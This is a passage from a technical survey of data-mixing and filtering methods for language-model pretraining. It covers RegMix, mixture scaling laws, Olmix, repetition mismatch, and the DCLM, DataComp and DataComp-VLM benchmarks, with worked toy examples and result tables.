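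*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single long proxy run with hundreds of short ones that can run in parallel. The method trains a tiny model on each of many random mixtures, fits a predictor that estimates a model's score from its mixture, and searches for the mixture with the best predicted score to use at full scale.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 512 models on 17 domains of The Pile, each with 1 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens. They drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that sum to one, and centred it on The Pile's natural proportions so that tiny domains rarely got a large share. Their better predictor was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and can score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds. They then averaged the 100 best candidates to protect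 against an error in any one prediction.

Liu and colleagues chose loss on held-out web text as the target for their predictor. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to track benchmark scores best, but in 64 larger models, web loss tracked most of the scores more closely.

To illustrate the regression with invented numbers, suppose a developer has web text, code and scientific papers, trains six small models, and measures each model's loss on a target text.

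| Web | Code | Papers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.20 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.10 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.00 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.60 |

The simplest predictor is a weighted sum of the shares. The best fit to these runs is

loss = 2.75 × web + 3.95 × code + 3.75 × papers

Its lowest value is at 100% web, and a weighted sum will always favour a single domain in this way. But the runs show that combinations do better than their parts. Half web and half papers would give 3.50 if losses simply averaged, and the actual loss was 3.00. Adding a term for each pair of domains captures this:

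loss = 3.0 × web + 4.2 × code + 4.0 × papers − 2 × (web × code + web × papers + code × papers)

This formula fits all six runs exactly. Its minimum is at 70% web, 10% code and 20% papers, so the developer would train the large model on that mixture. The predicted loss there is 2.86, lower than that of any mixture the developer tried. At 60% web, 15% code and 25% papers it is only slightly higher, at 2.875, so modest errors in the proportions do little harm. LightGBM learns such combined effects without a formula chosen in advance, but it needs many more runs.

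Liu and colleagues compared their regression-based mixture with others by training models with a billion parameters and averaging their scores over 14 benchmarks. The Pile's hand-set proportions scored 45.1, the *DoReMi* weights 46.8 and the regression-based mixture 47.3. Finding the regression-based mixture took about a tenth of the compute of *DoReMi*'s search. Training only on The Pile's filtered Common Crawl text, which needed no search, also scored 46.8, better than the hand-set proportions and only half a point below the regression-based mixture.

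### Predicting loss from mixture, size and tokens

The regression method ranks mixtures at one small scale. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and training tokens, can help predictions account for the scale of the final run. *Data Mixing Laws*, by Jiasheng Ye and colleagues, takes this approach, fitting a formula to small runs at several model sizes. *Chameleon* (2025) estimates that this search trains proxy models of 4 sizes on 20 mixtures each. By its estimate, that takes about a hundred times the compute of *Chameleon*'s own method, which trains one proxy.

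Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict the loss L on a chosen target text with the formula

L = E + 1 / (C₁α₁^γ₁ + … + C_kα_k^γ_k) + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the token budget and α_i is the share of domain i. All the other letters are constants fitted to small runs, 5 + 2k of them for k domains. The third term shrinks as the model grows, the fourth shrinks as the budget grows, and E is a floor that neither can lower. The mixture affects the loss through the second term, where C_i measures how much domain i helps on the target text and γ_i sets how quickly the benefit of adding more of it diminishes. If γ_i is 0.5, raising a domain's share from 5% to 20% doubles its contribution, and doubling it again takes a share of 80%.

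The mixture term doesn't depend on N or D, so this formula gives the same best mixture for every model size and budget. Shukor and colleagues also tested a joint law with 5 + 4k constants, in which A and B depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change with scale. They fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and checked the predictions on models of 3 and 7 billion. The simpler law was more accurate on five of the seven domains. Its error was 0.3% of the loss on C4, the older web dataset, and 4.5% on Wikipedia.

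Prediction errors of about one percent can be larger than the differences in loss between decent mixtures. In the three-domain example, the best mixture's loss is only half a percent lower than that of a mixture with noticeably different shares. A law that predicts losses well can therefore still choose poorly between good mixtures if its errors vary from one mixture to the next.

The best test of a recommended mixture is to train a model on it. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models, each on 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

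| How the mixture was chosen | Median CORE task score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 58 | 37 |
| Lowest predicted average loss on the training domains | 56 | 32 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 |
| Natural shares | 52 | 25 |

Both fitted mixtures beat both simple rules, and the choice of target made a large difference too. Li and colleagues also took half of the good examples for their quality classifier from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers. Aiming a mixture at such text seems to help for a similar reason, which is that the text resembles the tests. The small runs in the search used about four times the compute of one of the 7-billion-parameter runs, although Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough to fit the law for up to eight domains.

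Several groups have since published laws that outperform earlier ones. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the formula. Its mixtures gave higher benchmark accuracy than rival methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares mixtures from its own formula with those chosen by four earlier methods, including Ye's, Liu's and Shukor's, and reports the lowest loss for its own in all four settings. Each new method performs best in its own paper's comparison, probably because the results depend on the set-up. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing methods perform inconsistently because they estimate the constants in their formulas inaccurately. It instead keeps re-estimating the constants and adjusting the mixture during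 the final training run.

### Which details of the search matter

The Allen Institute for AI needed a dependable procedure for its Olmo 3 models, so Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested each choice in a regression search separately. They split DCLM's web text into 24 topics, fitted predictors to small training runs, and trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of each recommended mixture. They scored the models by bits per byte on the correct answers to 52 tasks.

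The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of domains. The recommended minimum is 3 × (m + 1) runs for m domains, or 75 runs for 24 topics. Earlier work assumed that the number grows with the square of the number of domains, in which case fine divisions would have needed many more runs.

The number of runs also explains much of the disagreement over predictors. With only 25 runs, a power-law formula called BiMix fitted best. LightGBM still fitted poorly at 118 runs. From 75 runs upwards, the best predictor was one adapted from Ye's law:

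score = c + exp(a₁α₁ + … + a_mα_m)

Here c and the a's are fitted separately for each task, and a negative a means that more of that domain lowers the error.

This formula has a single minimum that a computer can find exactly, but the mixture at that minimum did not produce the best model. A mixture pulled slightly towards the natural distribution performed better, despite a worse predicted score. Because the search selects the lowest prediction, it tends to pick a mixture whose score the formula underestimates. Staying near familiar proportions reduces this error.

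The search also has to account for how much text each domain has, or small domains with large shares will be repeated too often. Chen, Murray and colleagues cap each domain's share so that no document appears more than, say, four times in the final run. The cap works best when applied only in the search. When they also applied it to the small runs, the resulting model did worse, probably because those runs then covered too narrow a range of mixtures.

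Datasets change constantly while a model is in development, and each change would normally require a new search. Chen, Murray and colleagues avoid most of that work by reusing old ratios. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. Their method keeps the first three in the ratio 1:1:2, treats them as a single domain, and searches only for the split between that combined domain and the new one. If the search gives 40% to the combined domain and 60% to the new one, the new mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

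One study tested whether mixture ratios can be reused when a dataset changes, using a sequence of five changes that took the dataset from 24 domains to 64. Searching from scratch after every change took 832 small runs and improved the score by 12.2% over natural proportions. Reusing the old ratios took 216 runs, 74% fewer, and improved it by 11.6%. Reusing most of the old ratios but recomputing a few took 272 runs and improved it by 12.0%. The best mixture found this way reached the natural distribution's final score in about a third of the training steps.

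Reusing mixture proportions works badly when new data overlaps with old data. For instance, adding a code dataset sharply changed the best share for web pages about software development, so that share had to be searched for again. The method relies on a person to spot such cases.

The reuse methods need fewer runs partly because extra search runs add little. A search from scratch with about as many runs as the reuse methods still achieved a 10.8% gain, and roughly tripling the runs added only 1.4 points. All these gains are in bits per byte at one billion parameters, measured against an unweighted crawl with code and science added in proportion to their size. They would be smaller against a sensible hand-set mixture.

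### Do small runs rank mixtures as large ones do?

Every method so far depends on some version of this assumption. The usual check is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Liu and colleagues fitted their predictor to the 1-million-parameter models, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the real results of 64 models that were 1,000 times larger and trained for 25 times as long.

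Chen, Murray and colleagues, however, found that proxies with 15 million parameters or more had a correlation of about 0.9 with billion-parameter models, while 1-million-parameter proxies had a correlation of only 0.73. They also found from Liu's public code that the "1M" models were closer to 15 million parameters. This may just be a difference in counting, since Liu and colleagues leave out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and makes up most of a model that small. Either way, about 15 million parameters in total seems to be the sensible minimum for a proxy.

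A high correlation is also limited evidence that a method can rank the best few mixtures, which is what a developer needs. The test mixtures range from almost none of a domain to almost all of it, so much of the agreement may come from separating terrible mixtures from reasonable ones. The differences among the best few are much smaller.

#### Repetition mismatch

A more specific problem arises when a good source is small. A model reads a source of n tokens α × D / n times, where α is the source's share of the mixture and D is the token budget. At the same share, a short proxy run therefore repeats a scarce source far less often than the full run will. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, identified this as a main reason that mixtures tuned on short runs fail on long ones.

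One experiment mixed FineWeb with WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from Wikipedia's best articles, and looked for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. At a 50% share, a run of 234 million tokens includes WikiText once, while a run of 3.74 billion includes it 16 times. The short run greatly overstates how valuable WikiText will be in the long run, because the model has not yet seen any of the text twice.

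They fix this by shrinking the source in proportion to the run. For a run one-sixteenth as long, they keep one-sixteenth of the WikiText documents. Both D and n fall by the same factor, so the number of repeats at any share matches the full run. The table gives the best WikiText share they found for a model with 1.17 billion parameters.

| Tokens in the run | All of WikiText | WikiText shrunk to match |
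|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

Without the correction, the mixture chosen from the shortest run is 100% WikiText, which is off by 85 percentage points. The correction reduces the error to 10 points. Results were similar for abstracts from PubMed, a medical database.

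The 85-point error comes from copying a share from one short run, the crudest way to use the data. Zhou and colleagues also drew a straight line through the best number of repeats at the two shortest budgets and extended it to the full one. The error was 9 points, about the same as with the correction, but each mixture tested used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. With three or four budgets, the straight line was more accurate than the correction at this model size, so the correction mainly saves compute.

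The method failed for a model with 30 million parameters. That model did best when it read WikiText about 24 times, so the shrunken set contained too little distinct text for it to learn from. With two scarce sources, one short run was not enough, but two were enough for the 757-million-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues judged mixtures only by loss on the scarce sources, which favours those sources, and their runs were tiny by modern standards.

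Each proxy in this study had as many parameters as its target and differed only in token budget. But the best WikiText share in the full run was 75% for the 30-million-parameter model and 15% for the largest one, so a proxy with far fewer parameters than its target could point to the wrong share even if it repeated its data exactly as often. The repeat cap in *Olmix* does not solve this, since it limits repetition in the final run without making the small runs repeat their data as the large one will.

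#### Domains that change places

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, found that domain rankings can also change with the amount of data. Some domains swapped order between small runs and runs with ten times as much data. They also fitted power-law curves to the small runs for Stack Exchange and Hacker News, but the actual losses at the larger scale diverged clearly from both. They conclude that regression methods and scaling laws both rest on assumptions that often fail.

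This can be consistent with Liu's high correlation, because Liu's assumption is about the order of whole mixtures, and two domains can swap places while most mixtures keep their order. But it suggests that a search is least reliable when choosing between domains of similar value.

Yuan and colleagues went back to adjusting the weights during a proxy run. They found that the weights in *DoReMi* fluctuate sharply from step to step, so the average takes a long run to settle. Their method keeps a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single list of weights, and updates it using the loss on a validation set. The weights settle faster, and the researchers report matching the regression method's average benchmark accuracy on The Pile with 0.8% of the search compute. The method still learns its weights on a proxy model and applies them to a larger one, although they describe it as free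 of assumptions about scale.

### Choosing which mixtures to test

Most regression searches draw their test mixtures at random. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades, for example to find the best proportions of ingredients in a food. Each small run is an experiment, and researchers can choose more informative mixtures than random ones.

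They use a Scheffé model, the same type of formula as in the three-domain example above, with one term per domain and one per pair of domains. For Liu's 17 domains, this gives 17 + 136 = 153 terms, so they add a penalty that sets the weak ones to zero. Applied to Liu's published runs, the formula ranked mixtures about as well as a flexible machine-learning predictor, and its terms are easier to interpret. Several domains look weak on their own but lower the loss when combined with web text, so a developer who scored each source separately would have dropped them.

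Mao and Du then chose test mixtures to make the formula's predictions as precise as possible on average across the whole range of mixtures. In a simulation based on Liu's results, this recovered the useful ordering with about 25% fewer runs. No one has yet shown this saving with newly trained models or other datasets. Better-chosen test mixtures also improve only the estimate of how small models respond to a mixture. If a large model responds differently, because it repeats a scarce source more often or learns more from each pass, the search will still choose the wrong mixture.

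## Which wins when both are tested under one training recipe?

Most comparisons of mixing methods leave out strict filtering. But Liu's experiments included a filtered web set, which came within half a point of the best mixture. DCLM lets researchers compare a filtered dataset with a mixed one at fixed compute.

### DCLM's scales and rules

Li and colleagues extracted DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool from the Common Crawl archives of 2013 to 2022, leaving out later years to limit text written by language models. An entrant chooses one of five scales, builds a dataset, trains a model on it and scores the model on 53 tasks, 22 of which make up the CORE score. Entrants may not change the supplied training and evaluation code or train on the test questions. A supplied script shuffles all the text, so nobody can gain from document order.

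Each scale fixes the size of the model, the token budget and the size of the pool.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Pool tokens | Pool tokens per training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412M | 8.2B | 469B | 57 |
| 1B-1x | 1.4B | 28.8B | 1.64T | 57 |
| 3B-1x | 2.8B | 55.9B | 3.18T | 57 |
| 7B-1x | 6.9B | 138B | 7.85T | 57 |
| 7B-2x | 6.9B | 276B | 15.7T | 57 |

The "1x" scale uses 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research on scaling found to be close to the best use of compute, and the "2x" scale uses 40.

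In the filtering track, entrants select from the pool for their scale, a random subset of the full 240 trillion tokens. They may not add outside documents, but they may re-extract the text from the original web pages with a different program. They may also use models trained on outside data, such as DCLM's own classifier.

Li and colleagues limited the pools at the smaller scales because an entrant training the smallest model would need only about 0.05% of the largest pool. A filter that kept so little might win at the smallest scale, but it could never produce the trillions of tokens that a large model needs.

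In the mixing track, entrants may combine the pool with any freely available source, including their own crawl, but must document each source and its weight. Since an entrant can give every outside source a weight of zero, the best possible mixing entry is at least as good as the best possible filtering entry. Experiments can show whether the mixtures people actually use improve on filtering alone.

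### Web-only data against mixed datasets

Penedo and others released RefinedWeb in 2023 to argue that well-filtered and deduplicated web text alone can outperform datasets that include hand-picked sources. Li and colleagues compared it with three other public datasets by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of each. One of the three was Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI.

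| Dataset | Contents | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Web only | 36.9 | 19.8 |
| RedPajama | Web and curated sources | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| Dolma | Web and curated sources | 35.0 | 18.4 |
| C4 | Web only | 34.2 | 18.0 |

Li and colleagues took RefinedWeb's lead as evidence for filtering, but the datasets also differ in their text extraction. RefinedWeb used trafilatura, while the other three used Common Crawl's own, more cluttered text. When the same team varied only the extractor, at the 1B scale, trafilatura raised the CORE score by 3.8 points, more than RefinedWeb's 1.6-point lead over RedPajama. Better extraction could therefore account for the whole lead, and the curated sources might still have helped RedPajama. C4's last place fits this explanation, since C4 is also web only but used the poorer text.

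The order of the top two datasets did not hold at the 1B scale either. RedPajama scored 25.7 and RefinedWeb 25.1. The gap is too small to mean much, but it weakens the claim that web-only data had won.

### Adding curated sources to a crawl

A cleaner experiment holds the web text fixed and adds other sources to it. For each of four web datasets, Li and colleagues trained one model at the 1B scale on web text alone and another on 67% web text and 33% text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. They copied these proportions from Llama 1, whose recipe RedPajama also follows.

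| Web text | CORE, web alone | CORE, with 33% curated sources | Change in CORE | Change on all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| RedPajama's crawl | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The curated sources helped the three weaker web sets and hurt the strongest. The CORE gain also shrank steadily as the web text improved.

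The sign changes because the token budget is fixed. The curated sources take up about 9.5 billion of the 28.8 billion training tokens, and they replace an equal amount of web text. In the C4 run, they replace loosely filtered pages full of menus and notices, while in the DCLM-Baseline run they replace pages that a good classifier had put in the top tenth. The same curated text therefore replaces much better text in the second run, as in the toy example with textbooks.

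A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a mixture's score is the average of its parts, weighted by their share of the tokens:

mixed score ≈ ⅔ × B + ⅓ × S

B is the score of the web text alone, and S is the value of the curated sources as an addition. Mixing changes the score by ⅓ × (S − B), so it helps when B is below S and hurts when B is above it. Setting S to 29 gives mixed scores of 25.5, 25.7, 26.4 and 30.4. The measured scores were 25.9, 25.7, 26.5 and 29.9, so a single value of S fits all four results to within half a point.

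Scores don't average this way. The value of 29 includes any benefit from variety, so it is not what a model trained only on the curated sources would score. But the calculation suggests that this mixture stops helping once the web text alone scores about 29. There is no measurement near that point, although Li and colleagues had a suitable dataset. Their version of RefinedWeb's rules scored 27.5, and the formula predicts that adding the curated sources would have raised that by about half a point.

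Repetition probably did not cause the loss. RedPajama has roughly 150 billion tokens from these five sources, so a run that needs 9.5 billion of them doesn't need to repeat any.

The table also shows that the choice of web text mattered much more than mixing. Switching from C4 to DCLM-Baseline raised CORE by 7.4 points, while mixing in curated sources changed it by at most 2.2. Although mixing lowered DCLM-Baseline's score, its mixture still scored higher than every other mixture.

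This lead over ordinary mixed data also held when the training recipe changed. Li and colleagues trained separate models on DCLM-Baseline and RedPajama with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, two settings that control how training adjusts the parameters. DCLM-Baseline won each time, by 3.0 to 5.3 points. The datasets also ranked in much the same order with two other model designs, one of them quite different from the standard kind.

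### Filtering the added sources first

One objection to the mixing experiment is that it compares strictly filtered web text with unfiltered curated text. Wikipedia has stubs and GitHub has a lot of poor code, so a fairer test would filter the additions too. Li and colleagues ran the DCLM classifier over four of the sources, kept the highest-scoring documents and added those from each source separately to DCLM-Baseline.

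| Training data | CORE | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline only | 31.7 | 16.6 |
| With filtered arXiv | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| With filtered Wikipedia | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| With filtered books | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| With filtered GitHub | 30.0 | 15.2 |

Every addition lowered both scores. The test is slightly biased against GitHub, because a classifier trained on chat answers and simple explanations is poorly suited to scoring code. It may have kept readme files and comments and dropped well-written programs. But the classifier should work reasonably well on Wikipedia, and adding filtered Wikipedia did not help either.

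### Is the loss larger than chance?

The losses are small enough that chance could explain some of them. In their deduplication experiments at this scale, Li and colleagues attributed a difference of 1.0 CORE points between two methods to randomness in data sampling and model training.

The three scores for DCLM-Baseline at the 1B scale, 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7, give a rough idea of the variation between runs. Their standard deviation is about 0.75. The runs are not exact repeats, so some of the spread may come from small differences in set-up. If all of it were chance, the difference between two runs of equally good datasets would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and a loss of 1.2 or a gain of 1.4 would be unremarkable on its own.

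The pattern across the four web sets is stronger evidence than any single comparison. With curated sources added, the three weaker sets gained 1.8 points on average and the strongest lost 1.2. This 3-point difference is more than twice what chance would typically produce under the same assumptions, so curated sources probably help a weak web set more than a strong one.

The evidence that these sources harm a strong dataset like DCLM-Baseline is weaker. All four tests with filtered sources used the same baseline run, which scored highest of the three. Against the three-run average of 31.0, the run with filtered Wikipedia ties, the run with arXiv is half a point higher, and the runs with books and GitHub are 0.4 and 1.0 lower. These sources appear to have brought no visible benefit to DCLM-Baseline on these tests, but it is uncertain whether they harmed it.

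### What the experiment held fixed

Li and colleagues tried only one overall share in the main mixing experiment, and it came from a model with a much weaker web set. A smaller share could have done better. To see by how much, suppose that the curated sources alone would score 15, and that combining them with web text brings a bonus, as pairs of domains did in the regression example. A curve of that form that passes through the two measured scores is

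score = 31.1 × (1 − α) + 15 × α + 18.75 × α × (1 − α)

where α is the share of curated text. It gives 31.1 at a share of zero and 29.9 at one third. Its highest point is at a share of about 7%, where the score is 31.2. Tuning the share would therefore gain only a tenth of a point, far too little for CORE to detect. The curve is an assumption, though, and it would understate a source whose first few percent help a great deal. Tuning the five sources separately might gain more, since fitted mixtures did beat hand-set ones in Liu's and Shukor's experiments.

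The experiment will also undervalue GitHub and arXiv, because they displace other training data and the tests barely cover code and technical reasoning, where one would expect these sources to help most. CORE consists mostly of questions about passages, general knowledge and everyday situations. The wider suite adds about eight maths tasks, but none of the 53 tasks requires the model to write a working program.

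Li and colleagues also ran all the mixing experiments at the 1B scale. This choice has some support, because datasets ranked similarly across scales. Over ten datasets, scores at the 7B-1x scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the 400M scale, 0.96 with those at 1B and 0.98 with those at 3B. But, as with the rank correlations for mixtures, differences of a point or so can be misjudged even when the correlation is high, and the loss from mixing is that small.

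#### Fifty-seven pool tokens for each training token

DCLM also gives filters a lot of text to choose from. Its pools hold 57 tokens for every training token, so a filter can discard more than 98% of the pool and still fill the budget without repeating anything. The pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1.6% of the raw pool, or 0.9 finished tokens per training token, so the pools are almost exactly large enough for a very strict filter. The mixing experiments drew 28.8 billion tokens from the finished dataset of 3.8 trillion, so the filtered text could not run out.

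Developers of large models have less room to discard data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the whole DCLM pool is only 16 times as large. If a filter keeps 1.6% of the pool, a model with that budget would train on each remaining page about four times. Outside sources should compare better at that scale, because they would replace a fourth pass over good pages rather than a first.

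The high correlations across scales do not settle this, because every scale has the same ratio of pool to training budget, whereas in practice training runs have grown faster than the supply of web text. The correlations show only that the ranking of datasets holds for a larger model and a longer run when the pool grows in proportion.

### The image-text contest that came first

DCLM took its two tracks from an earlier benchmark for image data, where the pool was much smaller relative to the training run. For that benchmark, *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. Entrants trained CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. In the filtering track, they selected pairs from this pool. In the "Bring Your Own Data" track, they could add any source that did not overlap with the tests.

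At the largest scale, models trained on 12.8 billion samples, the same as the number of pairs in the pool, and the three smaller scales kept the same one-to-one ratio. Training on the whole pool therefore used each pair once, while keeping half the pairs meant using each twice and keeping a quarter meant using each four times. In DCLM, filtering does not require this repetition.

Filtering won anyway. At the largest scale, the model trained on the best filtered data reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. That was 6.9 percentage points more than the same model reached on the unfiltered pool. The filtered dataset, DataComp-1B, has 1.4 billion pairs, about 11% of the pool, so the model saw each pair about nine times. The same model design, trained with the same compute on LAION-2B, a public dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, reached 73.1%.

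So a filter does not need an enormous pool to be worthwhile, but this result may not carry over to text. Web captions often have little to do with their images, and a CLIP model trained on such pairs learns wrong matches. Junk text may do less harm, since training on a page of menus mainly wastes compute. If so, filtering helps more on image-text data and stays worthwhile there with more repetition.

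Outside data helped in this benchmark too. Gadre and colleagues added 109 million pairs from other datasets, less than 1% of the size of the pool, to filtered subsets and gained up to 1.2 points on ImageNet. The largest gain was about a sixth of the gain from filtering, and the additions were small enough to displace little of the filtered data. Still, they clearly improved a set that a CLIP model had already filtered. In DCLM, curated sources improved the more loosely filtered web sets but not DCLM-Baseline.

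Larger and less selective combinations had done worse in earlier work. Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on several public image-text sources, separately and in combination, and compared their robustness, meaning how well accuracy holds up on images unlike the usual test photographs, such as sketches. No source was the most robust in every case, and combining sources diluted the robustness of the best one. This looks like the same displacement effect, in which every added pair from a weaker source replaces a pair from a stronger one. According to Gadre and colleagues, earlier comparisons of sources used only 10 to 15 million examples, so the finding is stronger evidence against combining sources without testing them than against combining sources in general.

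### Vision-language models, where mixing won

The main evidence on the other side comes from vision-language models, which take in images and text together and respond in text. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *DataComp-VLM*, built a benchmark that applies the same approach to the training data for these models. They collected 160 datasets of four types:

- images with captions
- documents in which text and images alternate, as on a web page
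- plain text
- instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses

The collection has 6 trillion tokens. Entrants can filter, mix or reformat the data, or sample it differently, then train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on budgets of 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. The tests cover up to 52 benchmarks.

They conclude that "data mixing, not filtering, is key" to a good dataset. Li and colleagues had reported almost the reverse, that filtering with a model is key. Ludwig Schmidt, Jenia Jitsev, Sewoong Oh and Thao Nguyen worked on all three benchmarks, so this is not a dispute between rival camps. The team doesn't seem to have set out to prove either answer. EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project description from the European body that awarded the computing time, lists both the value of common filters and the best way to mix sources as open questions.

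Mixtures with a lot of instruction data improved more with scale than mixtures with a lot of captions, and the gap widened at larger scales. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best dataset for 200 billion tokens scored 63.6% on a core set of 33 tasks, 5.4 percentage points more than with FineVision, previously the best open dataset of its kind.

#### Why the pool changes the answer

DCLM's pool is a raw crawl, while EuroHPC JU describes the pool for vision-language models as drawn from open-source datasets and prior work. Other researchers had already chosen the images, cleaned the text and in some cases written the questions and answers, so much of the work a filter does on a crawl was done before filtering and mixing were compared.

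If a share p of a pool is useful, even a perfect filter can multiply the useful share by at most 1/p. That limit is 5 in the toy example, where 20% of the text is useful, and 1.25 in a curated pool where 80% is useful. An equally accurate filter can therefore improve the curated pool far less, while better mixing proportions can help just as much.

The four types also teach different things. A caption might say that a dog is running on a beach, while an instruction example might show a sales chart and ask which month had the highest total. A filter can remove captions that don't match their images, but no selection of captions will teach a model to read charts as well as chart-reading examples do. If the pool holds plenty of both types, their proportions matter more than small differences in caption quality.

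Scarcity of data does not seem to explain why Farina and colleagues found mixing more important than filtering. If entrants can use the whole pool, it has 30 tokens for each training token at the largest budget and 960 at the smallest. Even at the largest budget, a filter could discard over 95% of the pool without forcing the model to train on repeated data.

The two benchmarks also use "mixing" to mean different things. In DCLM, it means adding documents from outside the crawl. In the vision-language benchmark, it means changing the proportions of 160 datasets that are all inside the pool, which is closer to reweighting the topics and formats of a single crawl than to adding Wikipedia. The loss that Li and colleagues measured from adding outside sources therefore does not contradict a gain from better proportions within a fixed collection.

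The results do agree in favouring instruction-style data. DCLM's best classifier was trained partly on instruction data, and instruction-heavy mixtures did best for vision-language models. In a web crawl, useful explanations and answers are scattered across billions of unlabelled pages, so a developer needs a classifier to find them. If the instruction data is already in separate datasets, the developer can raise their weight in the mixture.

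#### How strong is the evidence for mixing?

The 5.4-point lead over FineVision shows that the new dataset is better, but the two finished datasets can differ in their contents, filtering and formatting as well as in their proportions. The claim about mixing rests on the comparisons of mixtures within the benchmark.

The result also depends on which filters the team tried. In DCLM, the choice of good examples determined whether a classifier beat simple rules. A better filter for vision-language data could likewise change the result, though a curated pool would still limit how much any filter could gain.

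The tests may also favour instruction data. Benchmarks for these models typically show an image and ask a question about it, and much instruction data has the same form, so some of the advantage could come from practice with the format. DCLM's classifier has a similar advantage on question answering, which is a reason for caution about both results.

*DecoupleMix* (2026), another paper on vision-language data, treats filtering and mixing as successive steps. It describes filters as tools for scoring or keeping individual examples, and applies its own method after that curation to decide how whole datasets should share a fixed token budget. It also notes, from earlier work, that the proportions of captions, documents that alternate images and text, and plain text materially affected the vision-language model MM1.

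*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that further curation can improve even instruction data. The company started with about 10 million single-image examples, many with answers that other models had already rewritten to be longer and show their reasoning. It removed duplicates, filtered the examples, changed their proportions and added synthetic data, while keeping the number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the new data did better, including on tests with several images, which the training data did not cover. But the company made all four changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from filtering.

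## How much of a filter's gain comes from changing the mix of topics?

Part of the gain that DCLM credits to filtering may really come from mixing, because every filter has an implicit mixture. A short formula gives its shares. Suppose domain k makes up a share a_k of the pool, and a filter keeps a fraction r_k of that domain and a fraction r of the pool as a whole. The domain's share of the filtered set is

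β_k = a_k × r_k / r

If science makes up 4% of a pool, and a filter keeps 60% of the science but only 15% of the pool overall, science becomes 16% of the training set. Every filter therefore changes the mix of topics as well as choosing pages within each topic. If most of the gain comes from the mix, a developer could get nearly the same result by reweighting topics and drawing pages at random within each one, but reweighting can't replace the filter if the gain comes from which pages it chooses.

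### Labelling the pages

Separating these effects requires a label for every page. WebOrganizer, a tool built by Wettig and colleagues, sorts a crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. The topic is what a page is about, such as health or games, and the format is what kind of page it is, such as a tutorial or a product page. Wettig and colleagues drafted the categories from existing web directories, classified sample pages with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and revised the definitions where the model's predictions were uncertain. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the predictions were split between the two.

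They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to reproduce the large model's labels, as FineWeb-Edu's builders had done with a large model's grades. They trained it first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier matched its topic 93.5% of the time and its format 91.8% of the time. When they reran the large model with a different random seed, it gave the same answer only 97–98% of the time. The classifier is presumably less accurate on the remaining pages, which make up 14% of the sample for topics and 21% for formats.

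Topic and format are almost unrelated in the crawl. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for identical ones, is about 0.10. Clusters made by automatically grouping pages by meaning matched topic (0.46) much more than format (0.13), so they would have missed most of what the format labels capture.

### Finding better proportions

Wettig and colleagues applied heuristic rules and deduplication to DCLM's pool for the 1B scale, which left 200 billion tokens, and selected about 30 billion of them for each model. To find good proportions, they used the regression search from *RegMix*, with 512 proxy models of 50 million parameters for each set of labels. They searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions.

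They allowed no domain more than 6.5 times its natural share because of a limit in the formula above. The training set takes 15% of the tokens and r_k cannot exceed 1, so no domain can grow more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7 times, without repeating documents.

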